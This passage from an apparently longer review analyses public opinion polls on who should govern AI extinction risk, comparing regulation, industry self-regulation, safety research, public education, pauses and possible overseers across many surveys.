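The same reasoning makes the results for policing and warfare less useful as evidence about self-regulation. The main users of AI in those fields are state police forces and armies, so a government that writes rules for military drones is regulating itself. People who prefer government control there may just think that a software company shouldn't decide how a country fights. The workplace is the closest case to self-regulation, because private companies would be writing rules for private conduct, and government's lead almost disappeared there.

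### Elites and everyone else

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 people they call elites, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. Among the elites, government's lead over companies was 8.6 points larger and safety's lead over innovation was 8.5 points smaller. The two groups did not clearly differ on national and international rules. Participants who correctly answered three factual questions about AI, such as which of four companies is known for developing it, also leaned more towards government.

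The comparison of elites was exploratory, not planned in advance, and may partly reflect differences between countries. China and India supplied 29% of all participants but nearly half of those with high incomes, and they also had the largest shares with high education. People in these two countries cared least about safety, and people in China most favoured government control. A group with many Chinese and Indian members would therefore look like Lundgren and Tallberg's elites even if rich and poor people within each country agreed completely. Lundgren and Tallberg describe no adjustment for country in this test, so it is weak evidence that elites and other people in the same country want different things.

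### What the experiment can show about extinction risk

The experiment did not mention extinction, so its results bear on the subject only indirectly. The most useful comparison is between participants who saw AI mainly as a risk to society and those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Those who saw it as a risk cared much more about safety, but their views on who should write the rules, and at what level, differed less from everyone else's. If fear of extinction works the same way as this general worry, it would make people demand stricter rules without greatly changing how many prefer government control to control by companies.

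Views on extinction risk might not follow the same pattern as views on AI in the workplace. People may tolerate self-regulation at work because workers can complain about a bad rule, a court can award damages, and parliament can step in later, but none of these remedies would be available after extinction. If humans lost control of an AI system, a private company would probably have been building and running it, as in the experiment's workplace case, where participants were evenly divided. But the stakes would be closer to those of warfare, where participants leaned towards government and most clearly wanted international rules.

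A YouGov survey of Britons on rogue AI is closer to the subject. It found that 64% thought companies should be legally liable for damage caused by their AI systems, and a similar share supported stricter government regulation of AI testing. YouGov interprets this as a preference for outside enforcement over industry self-policing. Respondents could support several measures, so the figures do not show which they would have ranked first, but they are consistent with the British results in the experiment.

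Adding a fourth topic to Lundgren and Tallberg's design, on AI systems that escape human control, would resolve much of this uncertainty. If government's lead over companies on that topic were closer to 15 points than to 3, the existing figures would badly understate support for government control over extinction risk.

### Voters and experts on AI risks

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, an older study, surveyed AI experts and registered US voters about 18 risks, from misinformation to the collapse of civilisation, and the policies they preferred for managing them. Both groups favoured international oversight over governance by national governments or companies.

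Voters and experts agreed on this even though voters thought the risks were more likely and more harmful than experts did, and wanted slower development. Similarly, Lundgren and Tallberg's worried participants differed from the others more on safety than on who should write the rules. The agreement between voters and experts may be less close than it looks, though, because two groups can share a favourite and still support it to different degrees.

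International oversight is hard to classify as either government or company control. It could mean a treaty that binds governments, which then impose rules on companies, or a watchdog that can only investigate and criticise. It may also attract voters who distrust both Washington and the AI companies. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment gave such people no similar option, because either governments or companies wrote the international rules too. This may help explain why their American participants showed no preference for international rules.

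### More than two options

Later American surveys have offered options besides government and companies. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults in spring 2025, asking whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options included the US government, private firms, a foreign government, a multinational partnership and a public-private partnership. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who picked an institution, the two kinds of partnership were the favourites, ahead of private firms and the US government. A public-private partnership resembles co-regulation. Choosing private firms doesn't necessarily mean choosing self-regulation, because someone could want AI companies to run their systems under rules that the state sets and enforces, as airlines do with aircraft.

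Sargent and colleagues also asked people to rate, on a ten-point scale, how important it is to monitor the most capable AI systems. In their model, each extra point raised the odds of choosing the US government over private firms by about 23%, and the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over private firms by about 36%. The link between concern and support for public authority looks stronger here than in Lundgren and Tallberg's study, but that may be partly because of the monitoring question. It mentioned the US government as an example of a responsible overseer, so people who like government oversight would have scored high on it anyway. Believing that AI needs an overseer is also closer to a view about who should be in charge than believing that AI is dangerous is.

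A poll can also rank companies first if it splits government into several options. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked 1,001 registered US voters who should regulate AI. The tech industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. But the three government options totaled 61%, more than twice the industry's share. About one in ten voters wanted no regulation.

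Gallup found about equal support for government rules and shared industry rules when people could choose both. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 54% of US adults thought the government should create rules for companies developing AI, and 53% thought companies should work together on a shared set of rules, so at least 7% wanted both. Only 16% would let each company write its own rules. Much of the support for industry rules therefore depends on all companies being bound by the same rules. For safety tests before release, 72% wanted independent experts to carry them out, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for each company.

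## How do scientific research and public education rank beside regulation?

The public probably ranks safety research slightly below regulation, but where it ranks public education is unknown. No published survey appears to have included regulation, research, education and self-regulation in one list of ways to reduce AI extinction risk. Any ranking therefore has to combine polls that cover one or two of them at a time, and only one part of that ranking is based on people choosing between strategies.

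| Strategies compared | Likely order | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and self-regulation | Regulation ahead | Direct: several polls made people choose |
| Regulation and safety research | Regulation slightly ahead | Inference from separate questions put to the same people |
| Safety research and self-regulation | Research probably ahead | Inference from different types of question |
| Public education and any of the others | Unknown | Nearby polls measure awareness or support for campaigns |

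Some little-known poll may still list all four approaches. The database that Dreksler and colleagues used holds about 1,800 questions from 218 studies, but it stops in 2023. The questionnaires closest to the subject leave out research and education. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* asks how likely AI is to cause extinction in the next decade or two, and then what "we" should do about the risks of advanced AI. The possible answers are to accelerate, keep the current pace, slow down or pause indefinitely, so someone who wants far more safety research but no change in the pace of AI development has to give the same answer as someone who sees no danger.

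Adding options to a survey can change which one ranks first. *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care* let 335 health professionals pick several ways to regulate AI chatbots in medicine. More chose government rules (60%) than self-regulation by technology companies (20%), as the public does, but even more chose guidelines from professional organisations (88%). These respondents were partly choosing their own associations, and the subject was clinical software. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that government would stay first if the public could also choose scientists.

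### Public money for safety research

The most useful evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 1,228 Americans in January 2025. Respondents answered questions about both binding rules and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated AI models and wrote voluntary safety standards.

| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Unsure | Support among those who took a side |
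|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory cybersecurity standards for developers of advanced AI | 68% | 9% | 23% | 88% |
| A law making the Safety Institute permanent | 56% | 12% | 32% | 82% |
| A bill that does the same and adds test facilities, research prizes and datasets | 47% | 16% | 38% | 75% |
| A foundation to raise private money for the Safety Institute's parent agency | 43% | 18% | 39% | 70% |

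The binding rule came first. It led the Safety Institute by 12 points among all respondents but by only 6 among those who took a side, so about half of its lead came from people who had no opinion on the Safety Institute. Few people know of such bodies. In Australia, Minderoo (2026) found that only 9% had heard of the government's announced AI Safety Institute or of the National AI Plan. People can decide whether companies should obey safety rules without knowing about a particular agency.

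None of the four questions mentioned extinction. The cybersecurity question was about foreign adversaries stealing AI technology, which worries many people who never think about AI escaping control. Part of the lead may reflect concern about that threat rather than support for regulation as a method.

The bill in the third row contains everything in the second row and more, but its support was 9 points lower. The longer description may have left more people unsure. Some may also have disliked the additions, because the prizes were for "AI breakthroughs", which could mean either more capable or safer AI. Paying to speed up AI was not popular in this poll. Asked how the United States should stay ahead of China, 45% of respondents preferred export controls and security requirements, and 25% preferred subsidies and lighter regulation.

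By June 2026 the gap in support between research and regulation had shrunk. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported authorising a federal AI testing office, while 72% of each party supported mandatory safety testing before release. In January 2025, 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans had supported the law on the Safety Institute, so most of the change since then was among Republicans. The new name may have helped, and so may the change of government, because the Biden administration had founded the institute and a Republican one was in charge by 2026.

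A testing office is also a borderline case between research and regulation. Finding out whether a model is dangerous is safety research, but an office that can block a model's release over a bad result is a regulator. Voters who supported the office may have had either role in mind.

The evidence comparing research with self-regulation is weaker. In the June 2026 poll, 62% preferred safety standards led by government and 24% preferred standards led by companies. That 24% isn't directly comparable with the 56% who supported the Safety Institute, because it comes from a forced choice and the 56% comes from a rating question, a format in which companies get much more support. Research is probably more popular than self-regulation, given how little support companies get whenever people have to choose, but the size of its lead is unknown.

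*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers answered a direct question about safety research, and 70% wanted more research on minimising the risks of AI. Putting the same question to the public would fill much of the gap in the evidence, and would avoid relying on researchers, who could benefit from more research funding.

### Safety research and a pause on research

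Many polls that mention "research" are about limiting it. In 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of US adults would support a temporary pause on AI research. Vesely and Kim found that 62.2% of participants in Germany and 63.5% in Spain supported "much stricter" oversight of commercial AI research. Both results concern the development of AI, so neither is evidence of opposition to safety research.

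A pause can depend on safety research. Both AI Policy Institute polls described a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research showed they would be safe. In January 2025, 48% preferred this ban to no regulation and 18% preferred no regulation. In June 2026, the split was 63% to 17%. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that most of the 2,000 US adults surveyed did not support developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable, which would also require research.

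That does not make everyone who chose the ban a supporter of safety research. Some may like the condition because they expect nobody to meet it, which would make the ban permanent. Others may have chosen the ban only to avoid the alternative, which was no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, support for the ban in June 2026 fell from 63% to 21%, and 66% chose the standards. Most voters, then, would let development continue while companies make their systems safe, as long as the law requires them to.

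Rethink Priorities (2025) showed about 2,800 US adults statements on AI early that year. On average, they responded slightly negatively to a statement in favour of accelerating AI and positively to those stressing its risks. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reports that Americans want safety, transparency and accountability to guide AI research. Like the views on acceleration, this is a view about how to develop AI, and someone could hold it without wanting to fund a separate programme of safety research.

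### Public education and campaigning

The figure that most resembles support for public education comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, runs to track attitudes to AI. In a 2023 supplement to the survey, 71% of respondents supported public campaigns to slow AI development, and the same share supported government regulation that slows it.

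A campaign to slow AI is advocacy because it tries to win people over to a conclusion, whereas a school course on how AI systems work and fail leaves pupils free to decide that the danger is exaggerated. Someone who wants every child to grow up able to use AI confidently at work may support the lessons but oppose the campaign.

Campaigns and regulation tied, probably because both questions were about slowing AI. Respondents trusted the government less than any other part of the AI system they were asked about, including companies and engineers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same data and found that people with more trust in government were more favourable to regulation. If respondents had been weighing methods, campaigns should have had more support than regulation, because campaigns do not require trust in the government.

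The 71% support for campaigns to slow AI is also too high to take literally. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) explains that the survey had 1,099 US adults and that percentages of agreement leave out people with no opinion. In the same survey, 49% of all respondents said AI development was too fast, 30% said the pace was fine and 2.5% said it was too slow. About 60% of those with a view therefore thought AI was moving too fast, 11 points fewer than supported campaigns to slow it. The questions on regulation show a similar excess. When asked about opposing regulation that slows AI, 37% agreed, and 71% and 37% add up to 108%, so some people must be inclined to agree with either version.

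Newer figures on campaigns are hard to find. Pauketat and her co-authors described the 2023 supplement as one-time, and the main survey focuses on AI systems that might have feelings. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave in 2025 with its own supplement but gives no results from it.

When a ranking combines several polls, taking the score for education from one kind of sample and the score for regulation from another could by itself reverse their order. In the late 2024 wave, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the same questions to 1,099 people from panels chosen to match the US population and to 1,510 people from Prolific. A ban on developing sentient AI had 66% support in the first sample and 57% in the second. That nine-point difference is larger than the gap between mandatory testing and the testing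 office in June 2026. The Prolific respondents also saw less risk in AI, even after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and politics.

Polls on AI literacy (how well people understand AI and can use it sensibly) mostly measure what people know, which is weak evidence of what they want. For instance, the Ipsos polls in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) track how many people say they have a good understanding of what AI is. People who say they know little may want lessons, or may want experts and officials to deal with the problem so that the public doesn't have to learn about it.

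Some surveys ask about training as part of a larger package. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked voters about local data centres whose AI systems would be subject to "guardrails", ranging from safety requirements to retraining for workers. Voters preferred these to unregulated data centres by 73% to 6%, but the retraining was meant to protect jobs, and the poll did not measure how much it added to support. Among the health professionals, those with more concerns about AI were more likely to support specialised training, but the correlation was only 0.145, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

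Future polls will also have to specify what public education would teach. Noetel (2026) argues that Australians will adopt AI once it becomes trustworthy, and that education campaigns about its benefits won't persuade them to. He relies on a survey of 933 Australians in which 9 in 10 said that safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust. That result supports the safeguards, but the doubt about education is Noetel's own inference, and it concerns teaching the benefits of AI, which has little to do with extinction.

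The effect of teaching people about AI's dangers is hard to predict. According to Dreksler and colleagues, people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, but can also be more worried about particular risks. Two people could support the same course because one expects it to calm the public and the other expects it to cause alarm. Voluntary events also attract people who are already convinced of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 93% of 89 people at a Harvard event on AI risk agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement before the event began.

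### Do people think research and education work, or that they cost nothing?

If a pollster asked people to rate all four strategies, and research and education scored 80% or more, it might be because people believed research and education would make extinction less likely. Or people might simply see no reason to object, because research and education don't seem to hurt anyone, while regulation restricts companies and may delay useful products.

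For education, the belief that it works seems the less likely reason. Respondents to Coleman and colleagues' survey rated ordinary citizens the least able of the listed actors to reduce extinction risk, and citizens can do even less about AI than about climate change, where they can at least drive less. The typical respondent in the 2023 AIMS supplement also expected AI to be more intelligent than humans within five years, which leaves little time for education to work, since a child starting primary school would still be there. Education could still help indirectly, since Dreksler and colleagues note that some ways of adapting to AI need public awareness to succeed.

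Research is harder to judge because Coleman's list of actors did not include scientists. The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey found that Americans wanted policy debates to focus slightly more on science (57%) than on the public's values (42%). This suggests moderate respect for scientific evidence, but it does not show that people expect scientists to work out how to control AI.

Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans what share of the world's income should go towards reducing extinction risk. The median answer was 11%, and the median guess at current spending was 2%. For a household earning $60,000 a year, 11% would be $6,600. The question did not say who would pay, and probably few respondents were offering to pay that much themselves.

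The foundation in the January 2025 poll had the lowest support of the four proposals, even though it would have cost taxpayers nothing. It would have raised money from companies and philanthropists, and the question mentioned that the agency was short of funds. Some respondents may have wondered what the companies would expect in return.

Support for one form of regulation held up fairly well when people heard a mild objection to it. The AI Policy Institute asked about mandatory cybersecurity standards twice in the same poll, the second time adding an argument in favour and the objection that the rules were burdensome and would discourage innovation. Support fell from 68% to 64%, and opposition rose from 9% to 15%. The pollsters did not ask a matching question about the Safety Institute, with an objection such as higher taxes or money taken from hospitals, so we don't know whether support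 for research would have held up as well.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by putting the same price on every strategy. A random half of the respondents would be asked: "Would you support or oppose this plan to reduce the chance that AI causes human extinction?" The other half would get the same question with the words "if it cost your household $100 a year, through taxes or higher prices" added. Everyone would then estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk. The results might look like this:

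| Strategy (invented figures) | Support with no price | Support at $100 a year | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 85% | 60% | 25 |
| Public education | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| Government regulation | 75% | 65% | 10 |

In this example, research leads regulation by 10 points when no price is shown and trails it by 5 when a price is shown. Research therefore loses 15 points relative to regulation when it no longer seems free, and education loses 20. If support for all three had fallen by 10 points instead, their order would have stayed the same, and cost could not explain it. People's estimates of how much each strategy reduces the risk would then show whether perceived effectiveness explains the order. If people thought education did almost nothing to reduce the risk but still supported it at $100 a year, they would have to value it for another reason, such as better schools.

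People can easily promise imaginary payments because they don't have to spend any money. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis reported that respondents would consider donating to organisations that work on extinction risk from AI, but considering a donation costs nothing either. A stricter version of the experiment would give each respondent a real $5 to keep or divide among three charities: one that funds safety research, one that teaches the public about AI risk and one that campaigns for binding rules.

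## What kind of regulation do people want, and who should run it?

Most Americans want the law to require AI companies to check powerful systems for dangers before releasing them. Many also say they support a pause in development, but far fewer choose a pause when the alternative is mandatory safeguards. Americans agree less on who should be in charge. Independent experts are usually the most popular choice, though pollsters rarely explain who would appoint these experts or what they could do if a company ignored them.

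### Rules like those for medicines, or like those for software?

One survey on regulation that does mention extinction comes from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Participants read about expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals at a wide range of work without supervision, and superhuman AI, which would far exceed the best humans at almost every mental task. They then rated reasons for and against building each. Sixty-six percent said the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, and no other reason scored higher.

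According to the Future of Life Institute, 73% of participants supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, while 12% opposed strong regulation. A similar share to the 73% wanted AI regulated like medicines, with extensive testing before deployment, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe.

Regulation like that of software came third, ahead of the pause, so at least 64% must have supported it. That share and the share supporting regulation like that of drugs add up to about 137%, so at least 37% of people supported both. This is odd because the two models differ so much. An American drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, whereas most software goes on sale without anyone's permission. Some people may have taken either comparison to mean that AI needs rules. The survey is therefore good evidence that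 people want strict regulation, but weaker evidence that they have thought about approval before release and prefer it to a lighter system.

Industry self-regulation was much less popular. Bryson Gillette lists the three most popular approaches in each of 27 groups, defined by characteristics such as party, income and experience with AI, and every approach listed is either a form of regulation or a pause. Even among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development had the most support, although 52% of them also supported unrestricted development.

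### Choosing between designs

Forced-choice questions show more clearly which regulatory design people want. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) includes seven such questions about AI models from the institute's June 2026 poll of likely voters. This table condenses their wording.

| Stricter option | Alternative | Chose stricter | Chose alternative | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails: developers must build in protection against extreme risks, including AI that evades human control | No regulation of AI systems or their makers; users answer for illegal use | 78% | 8% | 14% |
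| Focus on safety: the government reviews advanced models before release | Focus on opportunity: no new reviews, and help for US companies to develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Formal government review before wide release | Light-touch oversight: companies test their own models, and the government acts mainly once something goes wrong | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required review: companies must submit advanced models for a government safety review | Voluntary review: companies may let the government test them | 65% | 22% | 14% |
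| Temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Government-led standards: the government sets standards and checks that companies meet them | Company-led standards: companies write, follow and check their own | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Temporary ban, as above | Guardrails, as above | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Voters chose the stricter option in every comparison except the one between a ban and guardrails, where they preferred guardrails. Their support for guardrails also depended on the alternative. Only 8% chose no regulation, but three times as many chose company-led standards, which are a form of self-regulation. Some voters evidently see self-regulation as a real system of rules and would accept it, but would not accept having no rules.

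The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the first choice in the table includes no argument against guardrails. The questions on AI opportunity, light-touch oversight and company-led standards did give each side's case, and between 62% and 69% took the stricter option. Those figures are a better guide than the 78% to how many people want binding rules after hearing an objection. However, the objections were fairly mild. They mentioned red tape, slower innovation or companies' greater expertise, without putting a figure on the cost.

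The AI Policy Institute had run a broader comparison in June 2024, asking 1,481 voters about four approaches ranging from a pause to free development. *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that 80% preferred mandatory safety measures, with a government board certifying each new model before release. The figure for self-regulation, backed by prosecution if someone uses a model illegally, was 24%. The institute describes this as a forced choice, but the two figures total more than 100%, so people must have been able to favour more than one approach. The results are therefore closer to ratings and do not show how many people would have named self-regulation as their first choice.

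### Who does the testing?

The June 2026 poll also asked voters about single proposals, each with an argument for and against it.

| Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the most powerful AI must run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Developers must protect their systems against foreign governments | 70% | 14% |
| Legal protection for AI company staff who report dangers to the government | 69% | 14% |
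| A formal government safety review before release | 65% | 19% |
| A law making the federal AI testing office permanent | 64% | 17% |
| Government experts test models for national security risks | 59% | 23% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 26% |

The three most popular proposals put duties on companies or protect their staff, while the next three give the government more to do. The contrast is clearest for testing. A bill that would make companies run tests had 71% support, but only 59% supported tests by the government's own experts. The same people answered both questions, so the gap cannot come from differences between samples.

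One explanation is that people want the government to require tests but not run them. But the question about government experts described an existing arrangement in which companies cooperate with the government, and it mentioned no new duty, which some voters may have found too weak. It also covered only national security threats, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. The question on shared international standards did mention loss of human control, yet it had the lowest support in the table. Its opponents' argument, that American companies would have to slow down while China carried on, was probably more persuasive than a complaint about red tape.

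Three other statements in the poll, all about keeping control of AI, got more support than any proposal in the table. 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure someone deals with it. 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. These are the poll's closest questions to extinction risk, but they are also the easiest to agree with because they came with no opposing argument. The second also combines two claims, so a person who thinks the risk is small but would like Congress to look into it has no good answer.

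Removing the "not sure" option can raise support further. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of US adults supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment and 11% opposed it. Those shares add up to 100%, so none were counted as unsure. Excluding people without an opinion from the AI Policy Institute's result on mandatory testing raises support from 71% to 85%, close to Verasight's figure.

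### Support for a pause

Support for a pause is harder to interpret than support for mandatory testing, because it varies by more than 40 points across polls. Some of the highest support was for a September 2026 proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and to ban superintelligence outright. More than two-thirds of the 1,300-plus likely voters polled by Data for Progress agreed with the proposal, Common Dreams reported. The Quinnipiac University Poll of the same month offered US adults four statements about what AI companies should do. 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

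| Poll | Type of pause | What people could choose instead | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Until a federal regulator sets rules, with a ban on superintelligence | To disagree | Over two-thirds |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Until developers prove the technology safe | To oppose it or stay neutral | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Until research proves more powerful systems safe | No regulation | 63% |
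| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Until someone can evaluate safety | Slowing down, or one of two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Until research proves more powerful systems safe | Mandatory guardrails | 21% |

About two-thirds of people support a pause when the only alternative is to oppose it or have no regulation. When they can choose a milder restriction, support drops to between 21% and 30%. The two AI Policy Institute results are the best evidence that the milder option causes the drop, because the institute described the ban in almost the same words both times.

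Views also depend on the type of AI. The Future of Life Institute's survey had a second question on development, with answers ranging from never building the technology to building it as quickly as possible. For expert-level AI, 17% of respondents said never and another 40% said only once it is safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 30% said never and about 34% said only once it is safe and controllable, so 64% chose one of the two strictest answers.

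This is compatible with 21% choosing a ban over guardrails, because the two questions covered different systems. The AI Policy Institute's ban would apply to any new model more powerful than today's, while a ban on superhuman AI would let companies go on improving their products up to a point. In the June 2026 poll, at least 48% of voters (82 + 66 − 100) must have wanted no smarter-than-human AI without proof of control and also preferred guardrails to the ban. People can consistently want ordinary rules for current systems and a ban on the kind that might cause extinction. A poll question about a pause will miss this position if it doesn't specify which systems the pause covers.

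### The polls of autumn 2026

Four national polls within a month of each other show how much the meaning of "regulation" can vary. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, published on 30 September, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet "independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. This question is unusually useful because it states both a duty and the possible drawback of slower development, which does not seem to deter many people. On a similar Gallup question, Vigers and Lall found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules.

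At the start of October, MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The figure comes from the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, a survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies. The word "bipartisan" may have raised support considerably, because an agency that belongs to neither party would appeal to people who distrust the party in power. In another poll that autumn, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on it.

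The figures on the parties and the president come from the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises its results, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives more of the wording. About eight in ten US adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said this about protecting workers, and about half said it about promoting innovation. Like the Center for AI Safety's statement, the question about control states a goal without specifying how to achieve it.

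The lowest figure came from the fourth poll, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 66% wanted more regulation of AI, up from 60% in December 2025, and 12% wanted less. "More" is relative to the rules people believe already exist. A person who thinks the government already tests every model may want strict rules but not more of them. Navigator's 66% is therefore compatible with Quinnipiac's 86%.

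None of the four surveys measured demand for rules against extinction in particular. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents, so much of the support for safety standards must come from people whose main fear is misuse. Testing whether AI systems can help make bioweapons would satisfy them, but a system could pass such tests and still escape human control.

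### Agency, international body, experts or company

Three surveys let people compare possible overseers, although each gave the overseer a different job.

| Survey and job | Independent experts | National government | International body | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall: test AI systems before release | 72% | 48% | Not reported | 37% |
| Navigator Research: regulate AI (up to three choices) | 48% | 33% (new federal agency) | 21% | 21% |
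| Bryson Gillette: decide whether and how to develop advanced AI | Third | Second | First (international scientific organisations) | Fourth |

International scientific organisations may have ranked first because they are international or because they are expert. Navigator's results suggest that expertise was the main reason. Its survey listed independent experts separately from an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, and more than twice as many people chose the experts. The Future of Life Institute reports that about half of adults chose either international or independent scientific organisations, with national agencies a very close second to the international ones.

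People are more willing to accept an international overseer for a specific danger. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found 74% in favour of a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets autonomously, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it. That question named one type of weapon and did not ask anyone to give up a national regulator, whereas the 21% in Navigator's poll counts only people who preferred a UN-style body to most of the other institutions on a list. We can't tell from either result how people would respond to a treaty on superhuman AI, though such a treaty would be more like the weapons ban than like a general regulator.

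A national agency does well whenever pollsters ask about it alone. Navigator compared its new federal agency to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, an idea that Rethink Priorities had already put to Americans in 2023. The agency got 33% in Navigator's poll, compared with 74% in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, but Navigator's respondents could choose at most three institutions. The four shares in the table add up to 123%, whereas the total would have been 249% if the 83% of people who trusted at least one institution had all chosen three. Some people may have chosen fewer, but other institutions, possibly including other parts of government, probably received many of the remaining choices.

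Voters in contested states and districts also "overwhelmingly" favoured a new federal agency and a government-designed safety test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. The survey was apparently Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). Its pollsters picked policies that had won support from both parties in earlier surveys, so high support was likely and divisive proposals would have been left out.

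Most voters would let states regulate AI, at least for now. In the June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, 50% said states should be free to regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% said states should set their own rules, and 16% would bar states from regulating it. Most voters seem to care more about AI being regulated soon than about the federal government doing it.

Of the overseers in the table, AI companies came last or joint last in all three surveys. They may have had more support a few years ago. GovAI, a research centre then based in Oxford, reported in 2019 that Americans trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations more than the government to manage AI. That survey came out almost four years before ChatGPT and asked about trust, so it does not establish how far opinion has moved. The trust in non-governmental organisations fits the later preference for overseers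 outside the state.

Some people trust nobody on the list, including 17% of Navigator's respondents. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, one in five said they trusted no source of guidance on AI safety, rising to 30% among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact. In Sargent and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents rated the monitoring of the most capable AI at 6 or more out of 10, yet "none of the above" was the most common answer when they were asked who should manage such systems. Sargent and colleagues interpret that answer as having no opinion, but some respondents may have chosen it out of distrust. If so, the people most worried about AI could be among the hardest for any new regulator to reassure.

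### What could independent experts do?

Experts could do safety research, audit particular models, or write the rules and decide which models can be sold. Independent experts came first both when Gallup asked who should test AI systems and when Navigator asked whom people trusted to regulate them. This suggests that people choose experts mainly for their independence and knowledge, regardless of the job.

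Navigator described the independent experts as outside both the government and the AI industry, so choosing them was also a way to reject the other two. But someone still has to appoint the experts, pay them and give them access to models that companies keep secret. This is close to self-regulation if companies hire their own inspectors and can ignore the results, but when the law requires an inspection and a public authority can act on it, the experts are part of government regulation, even if none of them works for the state.

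Most Americans seem to want experts to examine AI systems and the government to have the power to act on what they find. Verasight's survey gives the best indication of this. In it, 89% supported independent review and 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of an AI system that poses a risk, so at least 69% (89 + 80 − 100) must have supported both. In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted experts to test AI systems and 48% wanted the government to, so at least 20% wanted experts to test them alongside the government, not in place of it.

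This is harder to count as support for scientific research as a separate strategy. Testing a finished model is one part of safety research, but learning how to make future systems controllable takes long-term work that isn't needed to meet any release deadline. None of these polls asked whether independent experts should get public money for that work. The 2024 AI Policy Institute poll came closest by asking voters to rank priorities from a plan for AI policy in the US Senate. Requiring safety tests was a priority for 63% and federal funding for AI research was a priority for 30%, but the stated aim of that research was to keep the United States ahead.

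## Why do people distrust self-regulation, and where do they accept it?

AI companies are Americans' least popular choice to oversee AI, and most Americans doubt that the companies will behave responsibly. Pollsters have rarely asked why. The best-measured reason is suspicion that companies propose rules for their own benefit. But people have even less confidence in the government, so distrust of companies can't by itself explain why most people want binding rules. People are most willing to accept industry rules when every company has to follow the same ones.

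### Confidence in companies and in the government

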